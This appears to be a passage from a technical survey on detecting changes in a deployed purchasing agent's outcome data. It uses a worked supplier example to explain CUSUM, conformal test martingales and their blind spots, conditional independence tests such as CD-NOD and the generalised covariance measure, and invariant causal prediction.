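An agent may be able to get outcomes sooner by paying for them, for example by hiring people to label images. This works only if the answer already exists. An expert can label a scan taken yesterday, but nobody yet knows whether a new 36-month loan will be repaid. *Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, 2021) adds that experts may answer too slowly for a fast stream, and that the cases chosen for labelling may be out of date once the world has changed.

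It also matters which cases the agent checks. A common strategy, called uncertainty sampling, requests labels where the model is least sure, because those labels improve it the most. Krempl and Spiliopoulou show that this can fail when a change occurs where the model is confident. The system never requests a label there, so it never finds the error and keeps its outdated model. The purchasing agent could make this mistake. It gives urgent orders an 80% chance of being on time and routine ones 50%, so it would check only routine orders and miss the drop among urgent ones. Krempl and Spiliopoulou recommend sampling from the whole range of inputs. If even one check in ten went to a randomly chosen urgent order, the agent would eventually detect the drop.

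### Early signs of the outcome

A proxy is something the agent observes after acting but before the outcome, such as a dispatch notice. Suppose A sends a notice within five days for 80% of urgent orders. Of the orders with a notice by then, 95% arrive on time, compared with 20% of the rest. This gives the usual on-time rate of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

If the drop happens because A's warehouse has slowed, the share of orders with a prompt notice falls to 0.4 and the on-time rate falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. The divergence for the notices is 0.38, higher than for the deliveries, so a CUSUM on the notices raises an alarm after about 24 urgent orders. With the five-day wait, that takes about seven and a half days instead of 24 days, and about 22 extra orders arrive late instead of 72.

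This works only while the link between notice and delivery holds. If A's haulier caused the drop instead, 80% of urgent orders would still get a prompt notice, but only 57.5% of those would arrive on time. The on-time rate would again be 0.5, but the notices would look the same as before. The proof about input-only monitors applies too, with the notice counted as one more input.

The link can also break in a way that causes a false alarm, for instance if A's new software sends notices a week late while the parts still arrive on time. And if A learns that customers judge it by its notices, it may start sending them before the parts have left the warehouse. A sensible agent would use the proxy for early alarms and run a second monitor on the delayed outcomes to check that prompt notices still lead to on-time deliveries, though the second monitor has to wait for those outcomes.

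Evans and G'Sell use a classifier's score as a proxy for a diagnosis. Their example is dengue, a viral disease for which a classifier estimates each patient's probability of infection from symptoms and blood tests. They want to detect an outbreak before anyone confirms the diagnoses. If the infected share of patients goes from π₀ to π₁, the ratio that CUSUM needs is

[π₁/π₀ − (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)] × score + (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)

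For a rise from 10% to 30%, this is 2.22 × score + 0.78. A patient with a score of 0.9 multiplies the evidence for an outbreak by 2.8, and one with a score of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. The formula assumes label shift, which means that infected patients have the same symptoms as before, and so do uninfected ones. If a new strain caused milder symptoms, infections could rise while the scores fell.

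After the alarm, the agent can revise its predictions for orders still awaiting results. At any moment there are about 200 such urgent orders. Once the agent knows of the drop, it should expect about 100 of them to be on time instead of 160, and the factory can plan for the shortage. *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, 2020) proposes scores for predictions that a model revises while it waits for the label. On electricity prices, the paper reports that some revised predictions were less accurate than the first ones.

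### Betting that nothing has changed

CUSUM needs a model of the outcomes before the change, whereas conformal test martingales need only the assumption that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The method first gives each completed example, an input with its outcome, a conformity score α for how typical it looks. It then ranks the newest score among all n scores so far:

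pₙ = (number of scores below αₙ + τ × number equal to αₙ) / n

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this. For each new p-value it multiplies its capital by f(pₙ), where f is a betting function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This limit covers the monitor's whole lifetime, whereas a CUSUM will sooner or later raise a false alarm.

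For the suppliers, a natural score is the probability of the observed result, estimated from the old records. The last two columns below show the drop and a new case, the routine collapse, in which A's on-time rate for routine orders falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Result | Score | Share before | Share after drop | Share after routine collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, on time | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
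| Urgent, late | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Routine, on time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Routine, late | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Late urgent orders have the lowest score, so with a long history their p-values fall below 0.1. On-time urgent orders have p-values above 0.6. A monitor could multiply its capital by 2.5 for a p-value below 0.1, by 0.625 for one above 0.6 and by 1 otherwise. CUSUM uses the same ratios. After the drop, the capital would typically grow a hundredfold in about 21 urgent orders.

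However, the bet loses steadily while A works as before, and capital lost over a year of normal deliveries would take a long time to win back. Practical betting strategies therefore hold some capital in reserve. The evidence also weakens if the monitor doesn't act on it, because scores from after the change join the ranking and begin to look normal.

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, splits the evidence of change between two martingales. One ranks each example only against earlier examples with the same label, so it responds to changes in P(X | Y). The other uses only the labels and responds to changes in P(Y). Vovk calls a change in P(X | Y), not P(Y | X), concept shift, and a change in P(Y) label shift. The product of the two martingales is also a valid martingale, so the total evidence divides exactly between them.

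Vovk tried this on 9,298 scanned digits from the US Postal Service, in their original order. The label-only martingale's capital rose above 10¹⁸, so the mix of digits had changed. The same-label martingale's capital reached about 10¹⁰, but it began rising only in the last 2,007 images, which form the test set. The digits in the test set also looked different from earlier examples of the same digit.

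The split is less helpful for the suppliers, because the drop changes both parts. The on-time share falls from 0.65 to 0.50, and the urgent share of on-time deliveries falls from 62% to 50%. The agent would do better to rank each delivery against earlier orders of the same type instead, which tests P(Y | X) directly. This is easy with two order types and thousands of past orders of each, but much harder when each input is a long list of measurements and no two inputs are alike.

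### What the score leaves out

A conformal test martingale can detect only changes that alter the distribution of its score. The routine collapse doesn't alter it, so the monitor would never detect the collapse, even with all the outcomes. Both results of a routine order have a score of 0.5, so together they still make up half of all scores and the p-values stay uniform. Meanwhile, A delivers one routine order in ten on time and B would deliver four, so the agent loses three on-time orders a day.

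Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructs a much larger shift that also leaves the score's distribution unchanged. The input X and outcome Y each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so the best prediction of Y is X/2. The score is the true conditional density of Y given X, which depends only on the size of the prediction error, Y − X/2. The shift moves the mean of X to 20 and the mean of Y to 10. The average error is still 10 − 20/2 = 0 and its spread is the same, so the scores have the same distribution as before. In a simulation with 10,000 examples on each side of the change, the martingale didn't grow, although the old and new points formed two completely separate clusters. When both means moved only to 2, the average error became 1 and the martingale ended above 10²⁵⁵.

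The same thing happens whenever the mean of Y changes by ρσ_Y/σ_X times the change in the mean of X, where ρ is the correlation and the σs are the standard deviations. This is a covariate shift, because both means change while P(Y | X) stays the same, though it could easily be mistaken for a hidden concept shift. The old predictions remain as accurate as before, and an input monitor would detect the change in X at once.

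Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the martingale misses the shift for the same reason that the predictions remain valid: the p-values stay evenly distributed. Conformal methods predict a set of outcomes, and as long as the p-values are even, that set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. This guarantee is of little use to the purchasing agent, because after the routine collapse the prediction for a routine order is still "on time or late", which includes every possible outcome.

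A different score can detect a change that the original score misses. In the Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry adds the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the old average relative to the old spread. The new average lies 20 units from the old one, and the combined score detects the change. The purchasing agent can give each of the four results in the table its own score, so that any change in their shares shows up in the scores. Another option is to run several martingales with different scores, though each then needs a stricter alarm threshold.

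A later paper, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, works out how much of any given shift a score hides. Let P be the old distribution and T the new one. Among all distributions with the same score distribution as P, let Q be the closest to T. Then

KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖T)

where KL(P‖T) is the divergence of P from T, with old and new in the opposite order from the delay formula. The first term on the right is the hidden part and the second is the detectable part. If the drop and the routine collapse happened together, the total would be 0.352, and the score in the table would hide 73% of it. The monitor would still raise an alarm because of the drop, but someone who judged the damage by its scores would miss the larger problem.

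The paper also tests the idea on images. The score was the highest class probability from a simple classifier of handwritten digits, so it used the image alone. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in a test stream with a letter picked at random from the five handwritten letters with the closest scores. The martingale behaved as it had for the digits. When the letters were chosen without this matching, its capital grew exponentially. A finely graded score is therefore unlikely to miss such a change by accident, but someone who knows how images are scored can choose them to hide the change. A coarse score, like the one for the suppliers, can miss even an ordinary, unplanned change.

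In theory, the ideal score for an example z is the likelihood ratio T(z)/P(z), which hides none of the change from P to that particular T. But it can hide other changes. The ratio for the routine collapse is 1 for every urgent order, whether on time or late, so a monitor built to detect that collapse would miss the drop.

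## How do conditional independence tests find the mechanism that changed?

After an alarm about late deliveries, the factory still has to find the cause, which could be the mix of orders, how supplier A handles them, or the staffing of A's warehouse. Conditional independence tests can distinguish these causes by treating time as another variable. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, neither gives any further information about the other.

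Let T be 0 for orders placed before a suspected change and 1 for those placed after. In covariate shift, X depends on T, but Y is independent of T given X. In pure concept shift, X is independent of T, but Y depends on T given X. These definitions match the earlier ones, and they let us check whether the world changed by using an ordinary statistical test of whether Y depends on T given X. The same test applies in reinforcement learning, with state and action as the input X and reward and next state as the outcome Y.

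### Testing the swap

The swap exchanges A's on-time rates for urgent and routine orders. Suppose the agent has results for 200 orders of each type before the swap and 200 of each after, and the counts match their expected values.

| | On time before | On time after | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 39.6 |
| Routine | 100 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 39.6 |
| All orders | 260 of 400 | 260 of 400 | 0 |

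The chi-square statistic compares each count with the count we would expect if T made no difference. For urgent orders, we would expect 130 on time and 70 late in each period. Every actual count differs from the expected one by 30, so the statistic is 2 × 30²/130 + 2 × 30²/70 = 39.6. The statistic for all orders together is exactly zero, but the statistics for the two order types add up to 79. If nothing had changed, that sum would exceed 6 only 5% of the time.

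Because the signal is so strong, the agent needs far less data. About 25 orders of each type from each period would give 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. After the 20-day wait, those results take two and a half days to arrive. An agent that repeated the test every day would need a stricter threshold and a little more data.

Squaring keeps the two differences from cancelling. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard test for grouped tables like this one, adds the signed differences instead. Here they are −30 and +30, so the test would miss the swap even though it accounts for order type.

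### CD-NOD

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, extend the idea to many variables whose causal graph nobody knows. Their method, CD-NOD, has three steps:

1. Add time to the list of variables and draw a line between every pair.
2. For each variable, test whether it is independent of time, first on its own and then given each set of other variables. If any test finds independence, erase the line between that variable and time.
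3. Do the same for each pair of ordinary variables, with time now allowed among the variables held fixed.

If a variable still has a line to time at the end, CD-NOD reports that its mechanism has changed. A variable with a constant mechanism can vary over time only because its direct causes do. Holding those causes fixed makes it independent of time, so step 2 erases its line.

The table applies step 2 to four changes. In the first, the factory makes three quarters of its orders urgent and A works as before.

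| Change | Order type and time | Delivery and time | Delivery and time, given order type | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busier factory | Dependent | Dependent | Independent | Order type |
| Drop | Independent | Dependent | Dependent | Delivery |
| Swap | Independent | Independent | Dependent | None |
| Unused supplier | Independent | Independent | Independent | None |

CD-NOD handles the first two correctly. It can also trace a fault further back if the data includes more causes. Suppose the drop happened because A's warehouse is now short-staffed every day, and A shares its daily staffing reports. Delivery is then independent of time given order type and staffing, but staffing depends on time. CD-NOD therefore identifies staffing as the mechanism that changed. If instead A's managers had stopped giving urgent orders priority, staffing would be independent of time and the line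 between delivery and time would remain.

The unused supplier leaves no trace in the records, so no test on them could find it. The swap does leave a trace, but CD-NOD misses it because the swap's effects cancel out when the test ignores order type. Delivery then tests as independent of time, and one such result is enough for CD-NOD to remove the line between them. Huang and colleagues assume that such cancellations don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness. They acknowledge that without it, their method finds only some of the changed mechanisms.

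An approximate cancellation can also hide the change. If A's routine rate rose to 0.75 instead of 0.8, the overall on-time share would fall from 65% to 62.5%. With 400 orders in each period, a test at the 5% level would detect that drop only about 11% of the time, so CD-NOD would usually still erase the line. An agent that already knows the graph can avoid this problem by testing each variable against time only once, given that variable's direct causes.

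### The kernel test and hidden causes

Real changes can be gradual and take any shape, so CD-NOD uses the date instead of a before-and-after label, and nobody has to guess when the change happened. It also needs a test that can find any kind of dependence. Suppose A's delivery times become much more variable but still average five days. Delivery time then depends on the date but is uncorrelated with it.

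Huang and colleagues use the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI). A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are, for example close to 1 for neighbouring dates and close to 0 for distant ones. KCI scores every pair of records for similarity in date and in outcome, then removes from both sets of scores what the inputs can predict. If records close in date still tend to have similar outcomes, the outcome depends on time given the inputs. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so a year of the agent's orders (7,300 records) would take more than 100 times as long as 1,500 records.

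CD-NOD allows hidden common causes only if they are functions of time. If the data is a single time series, those functions must also be smooth. For example, a long transport strike might delay A and also make more orders urgent. The date can stand in for the strike, so CD-NOD can account for it. But suppose the delays and extra urgent orders come from traffic jams on random days, equally common all year. The date doesn't predict which days had jams. If the factory then changed its own rules for marking orders urgent, delivery would depend on time whether or not order type was held fixed, and CD-NOD would wrongly report that A's deliveries had changed.

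### How well CD-NOD works

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with six variables and 600 to 1,500 records. Between 97% and 100% of the mechanisms it reported had changed, and it found 89% to 96% of all the changed mechanisms. The F1 score, which balances these two percentages, was 0.93 to 0.97. That score is weak evidence for the method, because four to six of the six mechanisms changed in every simulation, so reporting all six every time would have scored about 0.90. The share of correct reports is better evidence, since it would have been only 83% if all six were always reported.

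No one knows which mechanisms changed in real data, so the results can only be judged on their plausibility. CD-NOD flagged changes for five of ten Hong Kong stocks between 2006 and 2010, and for 37 of 80 US stocks over a similar period, including seven of the nine financial stocks. The estimated dates of change clustered around the financial crisis. In brain scans of a person who alternated between rest and a reading task, CD-NOD flagged changes in ten of 25 regions. Huang and colleagues compared the estimated change over time in four of these regions with the schedule of rest and task, and found correlations from 0.22 to 0.49.

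### The generalised covariance measure

A simpler test replaces kernels with two ordinary regressions. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose predicting each of the two variables from the inputs and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. With time and outcome as the two variables, the calculation for n records is

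Rᵢ = (tᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) × (yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ))

G = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here f̂ predicts the period from the input, and ĝ, fitted on data from both periods, predicts the outcome from the input. If Y is independent of T given X and the regressions are accurate enough, G has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when G is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

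With 200 orders of each type in each period, G is −4.4 for the drop, which clearly signals a change. For the swap, G is 0 because it uses only the overall average of the products, and the averages of −0.075 for urgent orders and +0.075 for routine ones cancel. Shah and Peters note that their test has power only when the overall average differs from zero.

One remedy is to transform the outcome using the input before running the test. If the agent multiplies the outcome of each routine order by −1, the two averages have the same sign and G becomes −9.4. The agent must choose the transformation before it sees the data. It can try several and take the largest result if it uses a stricter threshold to allow for the extra attempts.

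### When few mechanisms change at once

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) uses this hypothesis to choose between possible causal graphs. For each graph, its Mechanism Shift Score compares every pair of datasets and counts the variables whose distribution given their direct causes in that graph differs between the two. The true graph always has the lowest score, though others may tie with it.

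Suppose we didn't know whether order type affects delivery or delivery affects order type. After the drop, the correct graph needs one change, in delivery given order type. The reversed graph needs two, because both the on-time share and the urgent share of on-time deliveries fall, so the score picks the correct graph. After the swap, the graphs tie at one change each because the on-time share stays the same. Like CD-NOD, the score relies on faithfulness.

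Comparing datasets in pairs can isolate changes that pooling them obscures. Over several years, every mechanism may change at some point, so all of them depend on time in the pooled data, but perhaps only one mechanism differs between any two months. In simulations where the tests made no errors, Perry and colleagues found that their pairwise score recovered the whole graph when given enough datasets. Pooling the data, as in the first stage of CD-NOD, eventually gave no more information about the direction of the arrows than data without any changes.

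Very rare changes are as unhelpful as very common ones. Perry and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of finding the true graph. With two candidate graphs and 20 datasets, the bound is 89% if each mechanism differs between half of all pairs of datasets, but 22% if each differs between only a tenth of pairs. They also stress that sparsity is a hypothesis and hard to verify. It can fail when an operator most wants to know which mechanisms changed, because a pandemic or a strike can change many at once.

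Finding the changed mechanisms doesn't require learning the whole graph. *iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) avoids that step for systems in which each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus independent noise. The method uses the second derivative of the logarithm of the probability density, which measures the curvature of the log density. If a variable affects no others and has normally distributed noise with variance σ², the second derivative with respect to that variable is −1/σ² everywhere.

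iSCAN first looks for a variable whose second derivative is constant within each period, because such a variable affects none of the others. It then pools the periods. If the derivative is still constant, the mechanism is the same in both. Suppose delivery took about five days before a change and eight days after it, with a variance of 1 each time. The pooled density then has two humps, and the derivative ranges from about −1 in the tails to 1.25 midway between them, so the mechanism has changed. iSCAN removes the variable and repeats the process with the rest.

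This method doesn't assume faithfulness, so opposite changes like those in the swap would not cancel out. It requires that no hidden cause affects two variables, and its proofs assume normally distributed noise. It also needs continuous outcomes, such as delivery times instead of "on time or late". In simulations with 500 records per period and 10 to 50 variables, a fifth of which changed, it had a higher F1 score than six other methods. The simulated changes were large, since each removed up to three of a variable's causes.

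Sometimes the mechanisms that change belong to factors that nobody measures directly. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, give the example of 50 answers to a personality test that reflect five underlying traits. They prove that the changed traits can still be found if all the relationships are linear and the answers reflect the traits in the same way in every dataset. At most one trait may have bell-curve noise, which is nearly the opposite of iSCAN's noise condition.

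### Why no test works for all continuous inputs

The swap was easy to test because there are only two types of order. Suppose the input is instead the order's value in euros, and no two orders have exactly the same value. A test then has to compare each order with others of similar value and assume that the small differences don't matter.

Shah and Peters prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which Y is independent of T given X, its power is at most 5% against every distribution in which Y depends on T given X. This holds for any amount of data, and the same is true of other false-alarm rates. Such a test is no better at detecting a pure concept shift than an input-only monitor, even though the test has all the outcomes.

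The proof takes data in which a real change has occurred and hides the period in a distant decimal place of each order's value, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The altered data is almost identical to the original, so a test will raise an alarm about as often on both. But the exact value of an order now reveals its period, so T adds nothing once we know X. Y is therefore independent of T given X, and any alarm on the altered data is false. This means a test can't detect the original change often without also raising false alarms often on the altered data. Checking for that particular decimal place wouldn't help, because there are always enough other ways to hide the period.

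A milder version of the problem is realistic, though no real supplier depends on the twentieth decimal place of a price. Shah and Peters simulated two variables that each equal exp(−z²/2) × sin(az) plus separate noise, where z is the input and a sets how fast the curve oscillates. The variables are independent given z. For each sample size they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they could choose a value of a that made their own test raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Enough data would solve the problem for any one curve, but no sample size is large enough for all curves.

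A monitor that relies on a crude regression can raise false alarms when the inputs shift. Suppose A sends orders above €500 by a slower route, so 80% of orders just below that value arrive on time, but only 50% of those just above it do. The regression treats all orders between €450 and €550 alike. If the share of these orders below €500 falls from three quarters to one quarter, their on-time rate falls from 72.5% to 57.5%. The monitor would then flag a serious decline at A, although A has changed nothing.

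### What restores the guarantee

If the inputs take only a few values, the agent can run a separate test for each value and combine the results, as with the swap. It can also round continuous inputs into categories, but this works only when there are few inputs. Ten inputs with five categories each give almost ten million combinations, most of which would never contain two orders to compare.

The problem also largely disappears when the distribution of inputs is the same in both periods. Pairs of input and outcome then have the same joint distribution before and after unless P(Y | X) has changed. The agent can test for a change by shuffling the period labels many times and checking whether the real labels give a more extreme result than the shuffled ones. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) uses this kind of procedure when the input distributions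 are equal. Controlling its false-alarm rate requires no assumption about how smoothly outcomes depend on inputs. But if the inputs have shifted, that shift may have caused the alarm. A monitor can therefore test whether anything changed with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it needs further assumptions to determine whether the change was in the inputs or in P(Y | X).

When inputs shift, the tests usually rely on the assumption that the regression functions are smooth. The generalised covariance measure is reliable if the product of its two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. This requirement is modest because a good regression for the period can compensate for a poor one for the outcome. It is met if each regression's root mean squared error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With one input, it is enough that neither regression curve is steeper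 than some fixed limit.

The required smoothness grows with the number of inputs. With d inputs, the condition Shah and Peters give amounts to requiring that at least one of the two curves be differentiable roughly d/2 times. For 20 inputs that means about ten times, which nobody could check from data. A simpler structure can replace smoothness, for instance if only a few inputs matter and their effects are linear. Running the test does not justify such an assumption, but an engineer who knows the supplier may be able to.

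### Recent two-sample tests

Since 2024, statisticians have developed several tests of whether P(Y | X) is the same in two datasets. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) show in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the impossibility result still holds when the number of records in each dataset is fixed in advance, as it is for a monitor that compares this month with last month. They then offer two ways to build a test under extra assumptions.

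One method converts any conditional independence test into a two-sample test. Most conditional independence tests assume that each record's period is random, so the method randomly chooses how many records to keep from each period and discards the rest. With 400 orders in each period and the method's adjustment parameter set to 0.05, it would keep 688 of the 800 orders.

The other method reweights the old data to match the new inputs, as the performance estimates for covariate shift do, but then uses an ordinary test to compare the reweighted old outcomes with the new ones. If three quarters of orders become urgent when the drop happens, the reweighted old on-time share is 72.5% and the new one is 50%. The weights are easy to calculate for two order types, but with many continuous inputs the agent has to estimate them, and poor estimates can cause false alarms.

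*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) adapts conformal ranking to this problem. It ranks each new example against old ones, giving more weight to those with similar inputs, and averages the resulting p-values over the new data. The weighting extends the method to cases where no two inputs are alike, so deliveries can be ranked without earlier orders of the same type.

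*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) presents the newest test, which can handle outcomes with many parts, such as delivery time, cost and damage. It uses flow matching, a generative AI technique for turning random noise into realistic data. A model learns which direction to move each noisy point to reach a real outcome, given the input. If P(Y | X) is the same in both periods, the directions are the same too.

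Like the generalised covariance measure, the test multiplies the model's errors by the errors in predicting the period. But it checks whether the products average zero at every input, not just overall, so opposite changes at different inputs don't cancel. Zhu and Zhao prove that the false-alarm rate approaches its intended limit if the typical size of both errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. At 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and halving it takes 16 times as many records.

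With enough data, all these tests will also detect changes too small to matter. A retailer with 10,000 urgent orders a day could detect a fall in A's on-time rate from 80% to 79% from three days of results, but it should keep using A as long as B delivers only 60% on time. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) proposes a test that raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. For urgent orders, the retailer could set the threshold at 20 percentage points, because a fall of that size would make A no better than B.

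## What does invariant causal prediction add, and what does it miss?

A test of whether outcomes depend on time given all the inputs can mislead when some inputs are effects of the outcome or share a hidden cause with it. Invariant causal prediction addresses part of this problem by checking every subset of the inputs for one that is invariant, meaning that the outcome's distribution given those inputs stays the same. A monitor that uses this method raises an alarm only if no subset is invariant. This avoids some false alarms, but the monitor can also miss a complete reversal of the link between input and outcome, including the swap.

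### Finding causes by looking for what stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, designed the method to find an outcome's direct causes, not to detect changes. It needs data from at least two settings, such as two seasons, in which the inputs behave differently but the outcome's mechanism is the same. It has two steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty set, test whether the outcome's distribution given that subset is the same in all settings.
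2. Report the inputs that belong to every subset that passes.

Suppose the agent has A's daily staffing reports. As before, A delivers 90% of urgent orders on time when it is fully staffed, and 50% of orders on time in all other cases. In spring, 50% of orders are urgent and A is fully staffed on 75% of days. In autumn, 75% of orders are urgent and A is fully staffed on 25% of days.

| Inputs held fixed | On time in spring | On time in autumn | Same? |
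|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 57.5% | No |
| Order type | Urgent 80%, routine 50% | Urgent 60%, routine 50% | No |
| Staffing | Full 70%, short 50% | Full 80%, short 50% | No |
| Both | Urgent and full 90%, others 50% | Urgent and full 90%, others 50% | Yes |

Only the last subset passes, so the method reports order type and staffing as causes of delivery.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the chance that the method reports anything that isn't a cause is also at most 5%, however many subsets it tests. The true set of causes is one of those subsets, and when it passes, the method can report only inputs that belong to it. The method can therefore make a false report only if it wrongly rejects the true set.

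The guarantee does not cover how many causes the method finds. If staffing had been the same in both seasons, order type alone would also have passed, and the method would have reported only order type. Fokoué (2026), in *sHAIL-Causal*, notes that no amount of data fixes this, because leaving out a cause that never varies creates no difference between settings. If no input varies, the empty set passes and the method reports no causes.

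Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that if the settings differ enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. Adding an irrelevant input, such as the colour of the order form, to an invariant set leaves it invariant.

Patel also shows that the tests can easily raise too many false alarms. Two natural designs, both meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time, did so 49.3% and 100% of the time. A third came closer to 5% but still exceeded it. The 5% guarantee depends on the tests not exceeding their stated false alarm rate. No test can meet that condition for all continuous inputs and still have any power.

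### Data that arrive over time

A deployed agent has one long record, not a set of labelled settings. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, adapted the method to this case. They call a subset S invariant if one linear equation holds throughout the record:

Yₜ = μ + XₜˢB + εₜ

Here Xₜˢ holds the values of the inputs in S at time t, μ and B are constants, and the noise εₜ is normal with constant variance and independent of those inputs. The test fits this equation to the whole record and checks whether its errors behave differently in some stretches of time. The inputs may change at any time and in any way, and the user doesn't have to specify when. Pfister and colleagues warn against first dividing the record into settings by clustering or change detection, because the method can then lose its guarantee or some of its power.

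Invariant causal prediction reports no causes in two opposite situations. If no input ever changes, every subset of inputs may pass the test, including the empty one. If the outcome's mechanism changes, every subset should fail. Someone monitoring an agent therefore needs the result of each test, not just the final list of causes.

Repeating the tests as data arrive adds to the risk of a false alarm. Fokoué limits the total risk by dividing it among an endless series of tests. For example, the first test could have a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, for a total of at most 5%. By the tenth test the rate would be about 0.005%, so detecting a late change would take much stronger evidence than detecting an early one. Making the rates shrink more slowly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

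The number of subsets to test is another difficulty, since it doubles with each input and passes a million at 20 inputs. Fokoué found that a quicker search, which adds one input at a time, can fail to find the causes even when all of them vary, because adding one true cause can increase the differences between settings until the other causes are added too. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* reviews methods that work differently.

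Invariant risk minimisation, one of the methods in this 2026 paper, looks for a single prediction rule that is best in every setting. It too assumes that something about the outcome stays the same.

### Turning the method round

Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*, use the failure of every subset as the signal. (This is Shimeng Huang, not the Biwei Huang behind CD-NOD.) For each subset S of the inputs, they take the best linear prediction of the outcome at each time:

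β(S) = E[X_S X_Sᵀ]⁻¹ E[X_S Y], with error ε(S) = Y − X_Sᵀβ(S)

X_S always includes a constant, so with the empty set the prediction is just the average outcome. They then define two kinds of change:

- A regression change point is a time at which β(S) or the distribution of ε(S) changes when S contains all the inputs.
- A causal change point is a time at which β(S) or the distribution of ε(S) changes for every subset S.

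Every causal change point is therefore a regression change point, but not every regression change point is causal. The drop in A's on-time rate is a causal change point because it appears both across all orders and among urgent orders.

To detect a causal change point, they test every subset for invariance and raise an alarm only if all the tests reject. If some subset S is in fact invariant, then

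P(all tests reject) ≤ P(the test of S rejects) ≤ α

where α is the false-alarm rate of each test. Someone who runs 1,000 tests and acts on any rejection needs a much stricter threshold for each. Here no correction is necessary, because one passing test is enough to prevent an alarm.

In the simulations, two inputs caused the outcome, a third was an effect of the outcome, and a fourth influenced only the third. The test's false alarm rate was about 5%. Because the test compared the first half of the data with the second, it had the most power when the change came halfway through and the least when it came near either end. A monitor has to detect recent changes, which always lie near the end of the record, so comparing a short recent stretch with the older data would work better.

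Huang, Peters and Pfister also tried to date the change. One method tries each possible date and measures how unstable the most stable subset of predictors is on either side of it. In simulations with one causal change halfway through and a non-causal change at each quarter point, its estimates clustered around the causal change as the data grew from 250 to 4,000 observations. A standard method set to find a single change returned one of the non-causal ones. However, they chose the simulations so that every change in the outcome's mechanism counted as a causal change point, so the results don't show how often a mechanism change falls outside that definition.

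### A reversal that raises no alarm

Suppose Y = bX + ε, where X is symmetric about zero and the noise ε is independent of X. Now suppose b changes from 1 to −1, so increasing X lowers Y instead of raising it. Because −X has the same distribution as X, −X + ε has the same distribution as X + ε. The distribution of inputs and the distribution of outcomes, each viewed separately, are therefore unchanged.

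The test given X would reject because the coefficient has changed from 1 to −1. But the empty set remains invariant, so this isn't a causal change point and the combined test should not report a change. If X and ε each have variance 1, the old model's mean squared error still rises from 1 to 5.

The swap is the same problem with two order types. The overall on-time share stays the same, so the empty set passes and the combined test does not reflect the strong evidence within each order type.

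Approximate symmetry also makes the change hard to detect. If the mean of X were 0.1, the mean of Y would move from 0.1 to −0.1 when b flipped. The test of the empty set would need about 785 observations from each period to detect that with 80% power, whereas ten from each would be enough for the test given X. The combined test can't have more power than the weakest individual test, so it would also need at least about 785 from each period.

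Huang, Peters and Pfister accept that a mechanism can change without a causal change point, but their example contains an error. In it, X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. The effect of X₁ on Y halves from 2 to 1, while other changes keep the coefficients for predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ at 0.2 and 0.3. But with the noise variances they give, the variance of the prediction error rises from 0.1 to 0.225, so this is a causal change point by their definition. Dividing the new noise variances of Y and X₂ by 2.25 keeps the error variance at 0.1 and corrects the example.

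### An alarm when the mechanism is unchanged

Conversely, Huang, Peters and Pfister prove that a causal change point implies a change in the outcome's equation or its noise, if the equation is linear and its noise is uncorrelated with the direct causes. The second condition fails when a hidden variable causes both the input and the outcome.

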